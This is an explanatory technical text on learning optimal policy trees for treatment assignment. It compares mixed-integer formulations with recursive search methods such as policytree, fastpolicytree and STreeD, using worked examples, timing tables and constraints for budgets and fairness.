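In an invented example, a clinic has two features for each of four patients and has to decide whom to treat.

| Patient | Old | Severe | Score without treatment | Score with treatment |
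|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 |

Suppose first that the only constraint is that each patient's two assignment variables add up to 1. The solver then picks the higher score in every row, which means treating only patient 2, and the total is 5 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 19. This is the highest total any policy can reach on these scores. A tree with a single test can't reach it, because one test can't separate patient 2 from all the others.

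Linking constraints require the assignment variables to match a tree. If the tree tests severity, patients 2 and 4 reach the same leaf, so the constraints force them to receive the same treatment.

| Tree | Best treatment in each leaf | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Treating everyone and treating no one are equally good | 15 |
| Test age | Treat the young, not the old | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| Test severity | Treat the severe cases, not the others | 9 + 9 = 18 |

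The best tree with one test therefore tests severity. It gives patient 4 the wrong treatment, so it loses one point compared with the unrestricted policy.

### What the linking constraints do

A person receives treatment *k* at a leaf if two things are true: the person reaches the leaf, and the leaf gives *k*. With a 0-1 variable for each condition, the assignment is the product of the two. Products aren't allowed in a linear problem, but there is a standard substitute, which Justin and colleagues describe for a clustering problem. To replace the product of two 0-1 variables *u* and *v*, the modeller adds a new variable *y* and four constraints:

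*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *u* + *v* − 1, *y* ≤ *u*, *y* ≤ *v*

If *u* and *v* are both 1, *y* has to be 1. If either is 0, *y* has to be 0.

The flow formulation doesn't need such a substitute, because its constraints already make *z*(*x*, *n* → *t*ₖ) equal to this product. A person's assignment variable *z*(*i*, *k*) is the sum of these variables over all nodes.

The linking constraints also affect the continuous relaxation. Suppose the relaxation puts a share *a* of the top node on testing age, a share *b* on testing severity and the remaining share *c* on not testing. In the four-patient example, the highest total it can reach is 17*a* + 18*b* + 15*c*. Since the shares add up to 1, the bound can't exceed 18, and the solver can prove without branching that the severity tree is optimal, which is rarely possible in larger problems.

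### Counting the variables

With *n* people and *T* treatments, there are *nT* assignment variables. The flow formulation of Jo and colleagues has more, because it also records where in the tree each assignment happens. A tree of depth *d* has 2^(*d*+1) − 1 nodes. For each distinct combination of features, or profile, every node needs one variable for people arriving and *T* variables for people leaving with a treatment. The number of *z* variables per profile is

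(2^(*d*+1) − 1)(1 + *T*)

A depth-two tree with three treatments needs 7 × 4 = 28 of these variables. Seven track the route through the tree, and the other 21 track the treatment.

A classification tree needs fewer variables. In the basic model of Aghaei and colleagues, only correctly classified people flow through the tree, so one sink is enough for any number of labels. *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) gives a version in which people can reach this sink from any node, as in the policy model. It has two variables per node for each person, or 14 per person at depth two.

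| Depth | Classification tree | Policy tree, 2 treatments | Policy tree, 3 treatments | Policy tree, 10 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 33 |
| 2 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 77 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 165 |
| 4 | 62 | 93 | 124 | 341 |

In ordinary classification, every wrong label scores zero, so the model doesn't need to record which wrong label a person received. In a policy problem, the model must record which treatment each person received, because each treatment has its own score. For example, a patient who should have had the low dose may do a little worse on the medium dose and much worse on the high one.

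The model also needs more constraints. At depth two with three treatments, it has 35 constraints for each profile, compared with 21 for each person in the classification model. Each relaxation of the larger model takes longer to solve, and a solver may have to solve thousands of them.

### Merging identical patients

Jo and colleagues keep the count down by merging people with identical features into one profile and adding up their scores. Suppose a second young, severe patient joined the four above, with a score of 5 without treatment and 1 with it. The merged profile would total 7 with or without treatment, so treating the pair would no longer change the objective.

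Merging helps most when there are many patients and few features. Ten yes-or-no features allow at most 1,024 profiles, so a tree of depth two with three treatments needs at most 28,672 *z* variables. Without merging, the same tree would need 2.8 million for 100,000 patients. Merging helps much less if the analyst divides age and weight into many levels, because few patients share a profile.

### Two treatments

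When there are only two options, one assignment variable per person is enough, because a patient who isn't treated must be untreated. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if patient *i* is treated. The objective is then the total score with nobody treated, plus the gain or loss from each patient who is:

15 − 2*z*₁ + 4*z*₂ − *z*₃ − *z*₄

The severity tree treats patients 2 and 4, which gives 15 + 4 − 1 = 18, as before. With *T* treatments, the same step leaves *T* − 1 variables per person.

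A problem with two treatments can also be turned into a weighted classification problem. Each patient's label is the treatment with the higher score, and the weight is the difference between the two scores. Patient 2 has the label "treat" and a weight of 4, while patients 1, 3 and 4 have the label "don't treat" and weights of 2, 1 and 1. If every patient got the worse option, the total score would be 11. The severity tree classifies patients 1, 2 and 3 correctly, so its total is 11 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 18. The single-sink model can solve this version with 14 variables per profile at depth two, instead of 21.

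The smaller model stops working if the clinic limits how many patients it can treat, because patients who get the wrong treatment don't flow through the tree and so aren't counted. The severity tree treats patients 2 and 4, but only patient 2 reaches the sink. If the limit were one treated patient, counting at the sink would wrongly allow this tree. Enforcing such limits requires a model in which every patient flows through the tree.

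### Variables that come out whole

The most important saving is that the solver can leave *w* and *z* continuous and branch only on the tests and stopping points.

The severe leaf in the example shows why. Its two patients have a total score of 6 without treatment and 9 with it. If *w* is the share of treatment that the leaf gives, its total is

6(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 6 + 3*w*

This is highest at *w* = 1, so the solver can't improve the score by choosing a fraction. The same holds in any leaf, because a mixture of treatments scores a weighted average of their totals, which can't exceed the largest total. If two treatments tie for the largest total, a fraction may score just as well, but the analyst can then pick either treatment without lowering the score.

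The scores therefore make each relaxation larger without adding anything for the solver to branch on.

### A limit on treatment can bring fractions back

Suppose the clinic can treat at most one of the four patients. A tree with one test always puts two patients in each leaf, so treating either leaf would exceed the limit. The best such tree treats nobody and scores 15.

If *w* and *z* are continuous, the solver finds a better solution. The limit on the severe leaf is 2*w* ≤ 1, so the leaf's total of 6 + 3*w* is now highest at *w* = ½, which is not a whole number. That leaf scores 7.5 and the other scores 9, for a total of 16.5.

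Jo and colleagues suggest reading such a fraction as a probability, so that each severe patient has a 50% chance of treatment. This is a reasonable way to share out a scarce treatment, but if the clinic tosses a separate coin for each of the two patients, there is a 25% chance that it treats both and exceeds its limit. Drawing lots between them would avoid this. Either way, a reader of the tree could no longer tell which treatment a particular patient will get.

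If the clinic wants a definite treatment in every leaf, the analyst has to require *w* to be 0 or 1. *z* still doesn't need this restriction, because once the tests, stopping points and leaf treatments are whole numbers, each person has only one possible route. Restricting *w* adds 21 variables to branch on at depth two with three treatments, however many patients there are. The search can still become harder. In the example, the relaxation now gives a bound of 16.5 but the best definite tree scores 15, so the solver has to branch to close the gap.

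The limit is a disadvantage here because the tree is so short. A tree of depth two can single out patient 2 and treat no one else, which gives a score of 19.

Justin and colleagues describe a similar effect in matching, where researchers pair each treated person with untreated people who resemble them. The basic problem is to choose the pairs with the smallest total difference. A linear objective always has a best solution at a corner of the region that the constraints allow, and in this problem every corner consists of whole numbers, so a solver can ignore the whole-number requirement. But the two groups may still differ overall, for example in average age. In 2012, Zubizarreta added a penalty for such imbalances, after which the best solution without the whole-number requirement may no longer be whole. This made the problems harder, but mixed-integer optimisation could still solve them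 in practice, and the matches were better.

### Leaf averages multiply variables

Treatment scores are convenient for the solver because, unlike Kallus's leaf averages, they don't change with the tree. The average outcome in a leaf depends on who reaches it, which depends on the tests, so the model needs a variable for the average. In the version that Jo and colleagues wrote for their experiments, ρ(*n*) is the average in leaf *n*, and λ(*i*, *n*) is 1 if person *i* reaches that leaf. The objective sums λ(*i*, *n*) × ρ(*n*) over all people and leaves.

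The model replaces each product with a new variable η(*i*, *n*) and several big-M constraints. Further constraints make ρ(*n*) a real average. With outcomes shifted so that the lowest is 0, they require, for each leaf and treatment,

−M(1 − *w*(*n*, *k*)) ≤ Σ (η(*i*, *n*) − λ(*i*, *n*) *Y*ᵢ) ≤ M(1 − *w*(*n*, *k*))

where the sum covers everyone who received treatment *k* in the records. If the leaf gives *k*, both ends are 0, so ρ(*n*) must equal the average outcome of the people in the leaf who received *k*. If the leaf gives something else, the constraint has no effect.

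M has to be large, which makes the relaxation loose. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Jo and colleagues set M to the number of people who received the most common treatment. Suppose that number is 1,000. Suppose also that 100 people in a leaf received treatment *k* and all had outcomes of 0, so the true average is 0. If the relaxation sets *w*(*n*, *k*) to 0.9, giving the leaf 90% of treatment *k*, the upper limit is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. That is just enough to let ρ(*n*) equal 1, the best possible average.

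On the warfarin data, Jo and colleagues took about 285 seconds on average to find the best depth-two tree with doubly robust scores, and about 5,400 seconds with leaf averages. The products are probably only part of the reason, because the leaf-average model also didn't merge identical patients. The penalty that Bertsimas and colleagues added to leaf averages also makes the objective quadratic, and Jo and colleagues attribute the very large optimality gaps that remained after four hours to the quadratic objective.

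Using scores requires the analyst to estimate outcomes or propensities before the optimisation, which makes the optimisation problem easier to solve.

### When one person's treatment affects another

The objective is linear only because each person's score depends on their own treatment alone. That condition fails when one person's treatment affects other people. Viviano (2019), in *Policy Targeting under Network Interference*, studies such a case, using data on villagers whose friends' attendance at information sessions affected whether they bought insurance.

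Viviano's scores depend on a person's own treatment and on how many of their friends are treated. For each person and each possible number *h*, the model has one 0-1 variable for "at least *h* friends are treated" and another for "at most *h* friends are treated". Both equal 1 only if exactly *h* friends are treated. The objective multiplies this condition by the person's own treatment, and a third variable replaces the product. For someone with five friends, *h* has six possible values, from 0 to 5, so the model needs 19 variables instead of one.

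A stronger assumption avoids most of this. Zhang and Imai (2025), in *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference*, assume that people affect only others in the same group, such as a household, and that the effects of different members' treatments add up. The benefit of treating one child is then a single number that includes the effects on the rest of the household, and the model needs only one assignment variable per person. The assumption may be wrong, for example if treating two siblings together does more than the sum of treating each alone. The additive model is then only an approximation, but in Zhang and Imai's simulations it often still led to good policies.

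### Policies that add up points

The word "score" has a different meaning in a linear cut-off rule, where it is a weighted sum of a person's features and the policy treats everyone whose sum reaches a threshold. Unlike treatment scores, the weights are part of the policy, so the solver has to choose them. The "score-based" policies for seating pupils in *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (Chen and You, 2026) use weighted sums of this kind.

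A cut-off rule can do better than a short tree. In the four-patient example, suppose each patient's sum starts at −0.5, gains 1 point for a severe illness and loses 1 point for old age. The sums for patients 1 to 4 are then −0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. Treating everyone with a sum of at least 0 means treating only patient 2, which gives the unrestricted best of 19. The rule is also easy to read. But no rule of this kind can treat exactly the patients who have one of two gene variants but not both, whereas a tree of depth two can.

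Zhang and Imai and Viviano both use a mixed-integer version of cut-off rules that follows work by the economists Kitagawa and Tetenov from 2018. Each person has one 0-1 variable *p*ᵢ, which should be 1 if the person's sum, *x*ᵢ·β, is at least 0. Here β stands for the weights, including the threshold. The linking constraint is

*x*ᵢ·β / *C*ᵢ < *p*ᵢ ≤ 1 + *x*ᵢ·β / *C*ᵢ

The constant *C*ᵢ must be larger than the absolute value of any sum that the permitted weights could give this person. Suppose it is 2 for everyone. For patient 2, whose sum is 0.5, the constraint becomes 0.25 < *p* ≤ 1.25, so *p* must be 1. For patient 1, whose sum is −0.5, it becomes −0.25 < *p* ≤ 0.75, so *p* must be 0. The objective multiplies each *p*ᵢ by the difference between that person's two treatment scores. Cut-off rules can therefore combine treatment scores in the objective with a weighted sum in the policy.

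These are big-M constraints, with *C* as M, and as usual with such constraints, the relaxation is loose. In it, patient 1 could receive three-quarters of a treatment they don't get under the rule. If the weights are allowed to be close to zero, every sum can be too, and each *p* can then take almost any value between 0 and 1. The relaxation's bound is then about the same as the total for the best unrestricted policy, which an analyst could calculate by picking the higher score for each person.

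The solver has to branch on the *p* variables because they don't automatically take whole-number values. If 3,000 patients all have different features, it has 3,000 variables to branch on, compared with 37 for a tree of depth two with ten yes-or-no features. Merging identical patients helps here too, but cut-off rules are attractive partly because they can use exact ages and weights, and few patients match on those.

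Zhang and Imai acknowledge that large problems of this kind can be hard to solve. As an alternative, they replace the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*·β)), which turns each sum into a number between 0 and 1. A patient with a sum of −2 would count as 12% treated. Fast methods can then improve the weights step by step, but they can't prove that no better rule exists.

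## How large a problem can be solved, and is mixed-integer optimisation the fastest way?

With records on a few thousand patients, a general-purpose solver can find the best policy tree of depth two in a few minutes and prove that no better one exists. On the warfarin data, it could not do this for depth three within four hours. Search methods designed for trees have found provably best trees of depth five on similar data in seconds.

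### The solver's times on the warfarin data

Jo and colleagues gave each method six 2.4 GHz processors and up to four hours per problem. Each problem had 3,000 patients and three possible doses. At depth two, the flow formulation always found the best tree. It took an average of 192 seconds with direct-method scores, 255 with inverse propensity weighting and 285 with doubly robust scores.

At depths three and four, the solver hit the time limit on every problem. The average optimality gaps that remained, as a percentage of the best total found, were:

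| Score | Gap at depth three | Gap at depth four |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 13.6% | 9.5% |
| Doubly robust | 8.1% | 6.3% |

Some of these trees may be optimal, and they were useful even without a proof. With doubly robust scores, the unproven trees of depth four gave the right dose to 85% of new patients, compared with 80% for the trees of depth two, which were proven optimal.

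The gaps are smaller at depth four, even though the search is harder. This is probably because the solver's bound can't exceed the total for the best unrestricted policy, and deeper trees come closer to that total.

The leaf-average method with a penalty for bad predictions did far worse. Even at depth two, it had gaps above 150% after four hours. This means the proven bound was more than two and a half times the value of the tree found, which is too loose to give almost any indication of how good the tree was.

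The same experiments included policytree, a free package for the statistical language R. It took 2.35 seconds at depth two, about 120 times faster than the solver using the same kind of scores. It also solved a harder problem, because it used patients' exact ages, heights and weights, while the solver used five levels of each.

### Solving the two sides of a test separately

The policytree package uses an exact search that Zhou, Athey and Wager developed. Once the top test is fixed, the best subtree for the people who go left doesn't depend on the subtree for the people who go right, so the search can find each one separately and add the two totals.

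Let V(*d*, N) be the highest total score that a tree of depth *d* can reach for a group of people N. With no tests left, everyone in the group gets the same treatment:

V(0, N) = maxₖ Σ Γ_i(*k*), summed over everyone in N

Otherwise, the search tries every possible test and keeps the best:

V(*d*, N) = max over tests of [V(*d* − 1, N_left) + V(*d* − 1, N_right)]

The four patients from earlier had only two features, age and severity. To find the best tree of depth two for them, the search first tries age at the top. For the two young patients, the best subtree splits on severity and assigns treatment only to the severe case, which scores 5 + 6 = 11. The two old patients do best without treatment and score 8, so the total is 19. The search then tries severity at the top. The two milder cases score 9 without treatment, and the two severe cases score 10 if only the young patient is treated.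 The total is again 19, so both trees are optimal.

Searching the left and right sides of the tree separately greatly reduces the work. One version of the warfarin data has 29 yes-or-no features. A tree of depth two has three tests, so there are 29³ = 24,389 combinations. For each of the 29 possible top tests, the recursive search examines 29 tests for the left side and 29 for the right, a total of 29 × 58 = 1,682. Each further level multiplies the work by 58. At depth three the search examines about 98,000 bottom-level tests instead of 17 billion combinations, and at depth four about 5.7 million instead of nearly 10²².

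This is consistent with the earlier results on how hard the problem is. The computation still grows exponentially with depth, and a lopsided tree with seven tests can be seven levels deep.

After fixing the top test, a general-purpose solver still treats the rest of the tree as one problem, although the two sides are now independent. It may have to repeat much of its work on the right side for each possibility on the left.

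Features with many distinct values are the main difficulty for policytree. With 2,000 people and 10 continuous features, a node has up to 19,990 possible tests instead of 29. In *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025) timed the package on simulated data with three treatments. At depth three, the average time rose from 1.5 hours with 1,000 people to 12 hours with 2,000. Having twice as many thresholds to try at each of the three levels would explain this eightfold increase.

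### Skipping thresholds that can't win

Cussens and colleagues wrote fastpolicytree, a package that is faster than policytree and still guarantees the best tree. In every simulation, the two packages' trees had exactly the same total score. Much of fastpolicytree's speed comes from an upper bound that lets it skip many thresholds.

Suppose the search has split a group at age 60 into L on the left and R on the right, and found the best subtree for each. Raising the threshold to 61 moves the 60-year-olds, M, from right to left. Before deciding whether to solve both sides again, the search calculates the most the total could improve.

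On the left, any tree for the larger group scores at most V(L) on the people who were already there. It can't give anyone in M more than their highest score, so

V(L with M) ≤ V(L) + Σ max Γ, summed over M

On the right, take the best tree for the people who stay and apply it to everyone in R. Its total is V(R without M) plus whatever the people in M score, which is at least their lowest scores. That total can't exceed V(R), because V(R) is the best that any tree can do for the whole group. Therefore

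V(R without M) ≤ V(R) − Σ min Γ, summed over M

Adding the two inequalities gives a bound on the new split:

new total ≤ old total + Σ (max Γ − min Γ), summed over M

The package works out each person's highest and lowest scores once, at the start, so the bound takes very little time to compute.

For example, suppose the split at 60 has a total of 900 and the best tree so far has 920. The invented warfarin patient from earlier had doubly robust scores of 2.6, 0.7 and 0.3, a range of 2.3. If each higher threshold moves one such patient, the search can skip the next eight thresholds, because their totals can be at most 900 + 8 × 2.3 = 918.4, which is below 920. The direct method's scores for the same patient were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, a range of 0.4, so the search could skip about 50. So noisy scores with a wide range probably slow the search down.

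The package also caches the best subtree it finds for each group of people at a given depth, and reuses it if the same group comes up again. For example, the people who are over 65 and severely ill form the same group whether the tree tests age or severity first. The cache holds up to a million trees.

fastpolicytree also stores groups of people more efficiently. policytree keeps a separate sorted list for each feature and has to update all the lists whenever a person moves from one side of a split to the other. Cussens and colleagues found that it spends 25–30% of its time shifting entries in these lists. When most features have no more than 30 distinct values, fastpolicytree instead keeps a single list and re-sorts it for each feature. It doesn't need to sort at all for yes-or-no features.

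| People | Features | Treatments | Depth | policytree | fastpolicytree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30 yes-or-no | 3 | 3 | 82 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 10,000 | 60 yes-or-no | 2 | 3 | 40.9 minutes | 5.5 seconds |
| 2,000 | 10 continuous | 2 | 3 | 9.3 hours | 46.8 minutes |
| 2,000 | 10 continuous | 3 | 3 | 12.1 hours | 14.4 minutes |

With 10,000 people, fastpolicytree was about 450 times faster. The paper calls this "a 449% speed-up", which must be a mistake. With continuous features, it was 12 times faster for two treatments and 50 times faster for three.

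These times come from simulations in which treatments were assigned at random and only two features affected which treatment was best. The bound depends on the scores, so the gain on real records could be larger or smaller.

The type of feature affects solving time at least as much as the number of people. A problem with 10,000 people and 60 yes-or-no features took seconds to solve, while one with 2,000 people and 10 continuous features took at least 15 minutes. Sorting continuous features such as age and weight into levels can therefore save more time than switching packages.

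policytree also has an option to try only some of the thresholds. Cussens and colleagues set it to try every tenth threshold and compared it with their own full search. For 100,000 people with 30 continuous features and 20 treatments, the shortcut took 43.5 hours at depth two, and the full search took 11.6. With 1,000 people, the shortcut was slightly faster but lost a little policy value. The bound is a better way to save time because it rules out only thresholds that can't be the best.

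### Which problems a recursive search can solve

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and storing their answers for reuse. The program STreeD (Separable Trees with Dynamic programming) applies it to a wide range of tree problems. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, its developers, van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, set out exactly which problems it can handle.

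They call a problem separable if the best choice for any subtree depends only on that subtree and the tests above it. They prove that a problem is separable if and only if it meets three conditions. The value of a leaf or test must depend only on the people who reach it and the tests that led them there. Replacing a subtree with a better one must always improve the whole tree. And if a subtree breaks a constraint, no optimal tree may contain it.

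Treatment scores meet these conditions because a tree's total is the sum of its leaves' totals. Leaf averages seem to meet them too, even with the penalty for bad predictions, because each leaf's contribution depends only on the people in it. If so, the gaps above 150% came from how the researchers wrote the problem for the solver, and a recursive search could avoid them.

In Viviano's insurance problem, treating one villager can affect a friend in another leaf, so the best treatment for each leaf depends on the treatment chosen for the other. A limited budget also connects the leaves, because each treatment given on the left means one fewer is available on the right. STreeD can deal with this by keeping several subtrees for each group, such as the best one for each number of treatments used, and choosing among them at the end.

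STreeD uses bounds, a cache and a fast method for the bottom two levels of the tree. For each treatment, the program goes through the records once and adds up the scores of everyone with a given feature or pair of features. It gets the other totals by subtraction.

In the four-patient example, the scores with treatment total 15 across all four patients, 6 for the old patients, 9 for the severe ones and 3 for the patient who is both old and severe. The young, severe patient's score is therefore 9 − 3 = 6, the old, milder patient's is 6 − 3 = 3, and the young, milder patient's is 15 − 6 − 9 + 3 = 3. The same arithmetic works for thousands of patients, so the program can compare every pair of tests without going back to the records.

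The researchers compared STreeD with policytree and with the flow formulation on 225 warfarin problems. Each problem had 3,367 patients and 29 yes-or-no features, and each method had 300 seconds and a single processor.

| Depth | Flow formulation | policytree | STreeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 2 | 215 seconds, with 62% unfinished | 5 seconds | Under 1 second |
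| 3 | None finished | 96 seconds | Under 1 second |
| 4 | None finished | None finished | Under 1 second |
| 5 | None finished | None finished | 3 seconds |

The 215-second average covers only the runs that finished, so the average over all runs would be higher. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to MIO, because the researchers wrote their own version of the policy model by adapting public code for classification trees, and 300 seconds is a short limit for a solver. But Jo and colleagues allowed four hours on six processors and didn't finish at depth three either.

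Jo and colleagues found that doubly robust scores did best, whereas in the STreeD experiments all three kinds of score led to about equally accurate trees. The STreeD researchers wrote to Jo and colleagues about the difference but could not reproduce their results.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that the two groups simulated past doses differently. Jo and colleagues changed each coefficient in the dosing formula by up to 6% or 11% of its own size, while the later paper describes changing each one by up to 0.06 or 0.11 in absolute terms. The coefficient for weight is only 0.0128, so a change of 0.06 or 0.11 would be several times larger than the coefficient itself and would make the simulated doctors' doses much less sensible. The disagreement should not affect the timings much, because all the methods in the later comparison were solving the same problems.

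STreeD accepts only yes-or-no features, so its trees are the best possible only for the cut points the analyst has chosen. That restriction may not last, because a group led by Briţa extended exact dynamic programming to continuous thresholds in 2025, according to *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues also used dynamic programming for a harder kind of tree, in which every leaf holds a statistical model of what customers will buy at different prices. Fitting such a model takes much longer than adding up scores. Their program uses bounds to rule out most candidate leaves before fully fitting them. It avoided 99.98% of the complete fits and ran up to seven times faster than the same search without the bounds.

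### Changing one test at a time

Researchers can also give up the proof of optimality. *Optimal Policy Trees*, by Amram, Dunn and Zhuo, uses coordinate descent. This method starts with a complete tree and improves one test at a time, reassigning the best treatment to every leaf after each change. It stops when no single change raises the total.

In the earlier example with two gene variants, a treatment worked only for patients with exactly one of the variants A and B, and choosing tests greedily got 60 of 100 patients right. Whether coordinate descent improves on this depends on the starting tree. A tree that tests age at the top and variant A on both sides also gets 60 right, but changing the top test from age to B makes it perfect. If all three tests in the starting tree are for age, changing any one of them leaves the number at 60, and the method stops there.

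The usual remedy is to start from many random trees and keep the best result. This often works well. According to Jo and colleagues, experiments by Bertsimas, Dunn and Mundru confirmed that coordinate descent found high-quality trees. But coordinate descent, like greedy methods, provides no bound.

*Prescribe-then-Select* (2025) uses policy trees to choose between decision-making procedures. Because the result depends on the random starts, it trains several trees and combines their choices by vote. This makes the choice more stable, but the combined vote is not a single rule that a person can read.

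### Choosing whole rules

The flow formulation builds a tree node by node. Another kind of MIO model chooses complete rules, such as "if the patient is young and severely ill, treat." Each rule is a path from the top of a tree to a leaf. The total score of everyone a rule covers is a fixed number, which the analyst can calculate in advance.

In Drissi, Ettl and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)*, a variable *z*ⱼ is 1 if the policy uses rule *j*, and *r*ⱼ is that rule's total score. Leaving out side constraints, the problem is:

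maximise Σⱼ *r*ⱼ *z*ⱼ

subject to exactly one chosen rule covering each person, and at most *l* chosen rules

The main difficulty is the number of possible rules. With ten yes-or-no features, a rule can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore each one, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. With three doses, that makes 177,147 rules. Allowing at most two conditions per rule cuts the number to 603, which a solver can easily handle all at once. With 30 features and up to four conditions per rule, still with three doses, there are about 1.4 million rules.

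Column generation avoids listing every possible rule. The solver starts with a few rules and solves the continuous relaxation. The solution gives each person a dual value, which measures how much covering that person contributes to the current total. A new rule is worth adding if its score exceeds the sum of the dual values of the people it covers and the dual value of one of the *l* places. The program searches for such rules, adds them and solves the relaxation again.

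Suppose the clinic with four patients wants at most two rules, and the solver starts with "treat nobody", which scores 15. The dual values can then be the patients' scores without treatment, which are 5, 2, 4 and 4.

1. The rule "treat severe cases" scores 9. The two severe patients' prices add up to only 6, so the program adds the rule.
2. The solver can't use that rule yet, because no other rule covers just the milder cases. The total stays at 15, but the severe patients' prices rise to 9 together, which leaves 6 for the other two.
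3. The rule "don't treat milder cases" also scores 9, which is more than 6, so the program adds it.
4. The two new rules together score 18. No other rule is now worth adding.

When no rule is worth adding, the solver has found the best solution to the relaxation over all possible rules, including those it never listed. The value of this solution is an upper bound on the value of any policy of this kind. In the example, the solution is already a policy made of whole rules, but in larger problems it may use half of one rule and half of another.

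Drissi and colleagues then restore the whole-number requirement and solve the problem again with the rules generated so far. This step can miss the best whole-number policy, which might need a rule that was not generated while solving the relaxation. Continuing to generate rules while branching would remove this risk but take more computing time. The method therefore usually finds a good policy and a bound on how far it is from the best, without proving that it is the best.

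Drissi and colleagues prove that, if each feature has a limited number of values, the time to solve the relaxation grows only polynomially with the number of features and people for any fixed depth. The proof doesn't cover the whole-number step, which is normally what makes such problems hard. For speed comparisons with other methods, they refer to a 2022 conference paper. An airline used their method in 2023 to set prices with up to 50 rules per market, so it can produce policies much larger than a tree of depth two.

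### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | Features | Example of a solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow formulation | Best tree, or an optimality gap if stopped early | In levels | Depth 2, 3,000 people, about 3 to 5 minutes |
| policytree | Best tree | Continuous or in levels | Depth 3, 3,367 people, 29 yes-or-no features, 96 seconds |
| fastpolicytree | Best tree | Continuous or in levels | Depth 3, 10,000 people, 60 yes-or-no features, 5 seconds |
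| STreeD | Best tree | Yes-or-no only | Depth 5, 3,367 people, 29 features, 3 seconds |
| Coordinate descent | No single change to a test improves the tree | Continuous or in levels | No comparable time |
| Column generation | A bound, if rule generation runs to the end | In levels | Up to 50 rules per market, no comparable time |

The times come from different computers, datasets and time limits, so small differences between rows mean nothing. Jo and colleagues used six processors, the STreeD researchers used one, and the two groups ran different versions of the Gurobi solver. These variations are less likely to explain hundredfold differences, especially as policytree was faster than the flow formulation in both sets of experiments when the two methods ran on the same machines.

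It is unclear whether fastpolicytree or STreeD is faster. Cussens and colleagues timed fastpolicytree only against policytree. Their simulation closest to the warfarin problems had 5,000 people, 30 yes-or-no features and three treatments, and fastpolicytree took 0.4 seconds on it at depth three. STreeD took under a second on the warfarin data, so both are probably fast enough for most purposes.

### How much mixed-integer optimisation itself contributes

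A tree of depth two is easy to find mainly because the analyst has fixed the treatment scores, limited the features to a few levels, and kept the tree short before picking a search method. Recursive methods benefit from the same choices. They also use the fact that the two sides of a tree are independent, which a general-purpose solver has to detect.

Better models have made MIO much faster than it was with leaf averages. But Zhou and colleagues also tried an MIO version of their own problem and, according to Cussens and colleagues, had trouble scaling it up. None of the experiments described here found a size or depth at which MIO was the fastest way to find the best tree.

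MIO has the advantage that an unfinished run still gives a useful bound, such as the 1.5% gap at depth four. A recursive search stopped halfway gives the best tree so far, but usually only a loose bound on the tests it hasn't tried. The better bound matters less when the recursive search finishes in three seconds.

The stronger argument for MIO is that it is easy to adapt. An analyst can add any linear requirement to the model in a line or two, even one that connects people in different leaves. With a recursive method, someone first has to show that the new problem is separable, and may then have to write new code. STreeD already handles some budget and fairness limits, so this advantage is smaller than it was when Jo and colleagues wrote that recursive methods could not include such constraints. If an analyst only needs a short tree with the highest possible score, a recursive search is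 faster, judging by the timings.

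## What can the optimisation model enforce besides a high average outcome?

A city that allocates housing has a limited number of flats, and it may also have to offer them to different racial groups at similar rates. These side constraints apply to the policy as a whole, so nobody can check them by looking at one person at a time. The optimisation model already contains the variables needed to express many of them.

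### From requirement to constraint

In the flow formulation, *z*(*x*, *n* → *t*ₖ) is 1 if people with features *x* receive treatment *k* at node *n*. Its sum over all nodes, *z*(*x*, *k*), is 1 if they receive treatment *k* anywhere in the tree. *N* is the number of people in the records, and *N*(*x*) is the number with features *x*. The constraints below all come from Jo and colleagues, in slightly simpler notation.

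A cap of *M* leaves keeps the tree small:

Σₙ *p*(*n*) ≤ *M*

Since *p*(*n*) is 1 at every node that gives a treatment, the sum equals the number of leaves. A tree with *M* leaves has *M* − 1 tests, so the constraint also limits the number of tests. With a depth of three and a cap of five leaves, some people can go through three tests while others go through one or two.

If at most a share *C*ₖ of people can receive treatment *k*, the budget constraint is:

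Σₓ *N*(*x*) *z*(*x*, *k*) ≤ *C*ₖ*N*

The left side is the number of people who receive the treatment. With 1,000 patients and a share of 5%, it can't exceed 50.

For equal treatment rates, let *N*_g be the number of people in group *g* and *N*_g(*x*) the number of them with features *x*. The share of the group that receives treatment *k* is

*R*(*g*, *k*) = Σₓ *N*_g(*x*) *z*(*x*, *k*) / *N*_g

The group sizes are fixed numbers, so this is linear. To keep the rates of groups *g* and *h* within δ of each other, the analyst requires

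−δ ≤ *R*(*g*, *k*) − *R*(*h*, *k*) ≤ δ

The analyst needs to know which group each person in the records belongs to, but the tree doesn't have to test for it. Analysts usually leave race and similar features out of the tree.

Equal rates may be the wrong goal if one group has greater needs. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B are in severe need, and a city houses exactly those people. The resulting rates of 40% and 20% violate the constraint, even though the city has treated people with the same need alike. The model can instead apply the constraint separately at each level of need, counting only the people at that level in both the sums and the group sizes.

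The last requirement is a floor on each group's average outcome:

Σₓ Σₖ Γ_g(*x*, *k*) *z*(*x*, *k*) ≥ γ_g*N*_g

Here Γ_g(*x*, *k*) is the total treatment score for *k* among members of group *g* with features *x*, and γ_g is the lowest acceptable average. If γ_g is set to each group's average recorded outcome, no group does worse than before, as measured by the scores. Alternatively, the model can use the same minimum for every group and raise it as far as possible, which protects whichever group is worst off.

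Unlike a limit on the gap between groups, a floor on each group's average outcome cannot be met just by making the better-off group worse off. If two groups have average outcomes of 0.8 and 0.7, a policy can close the gap by lowering the first to 0.7, which helps nobody.

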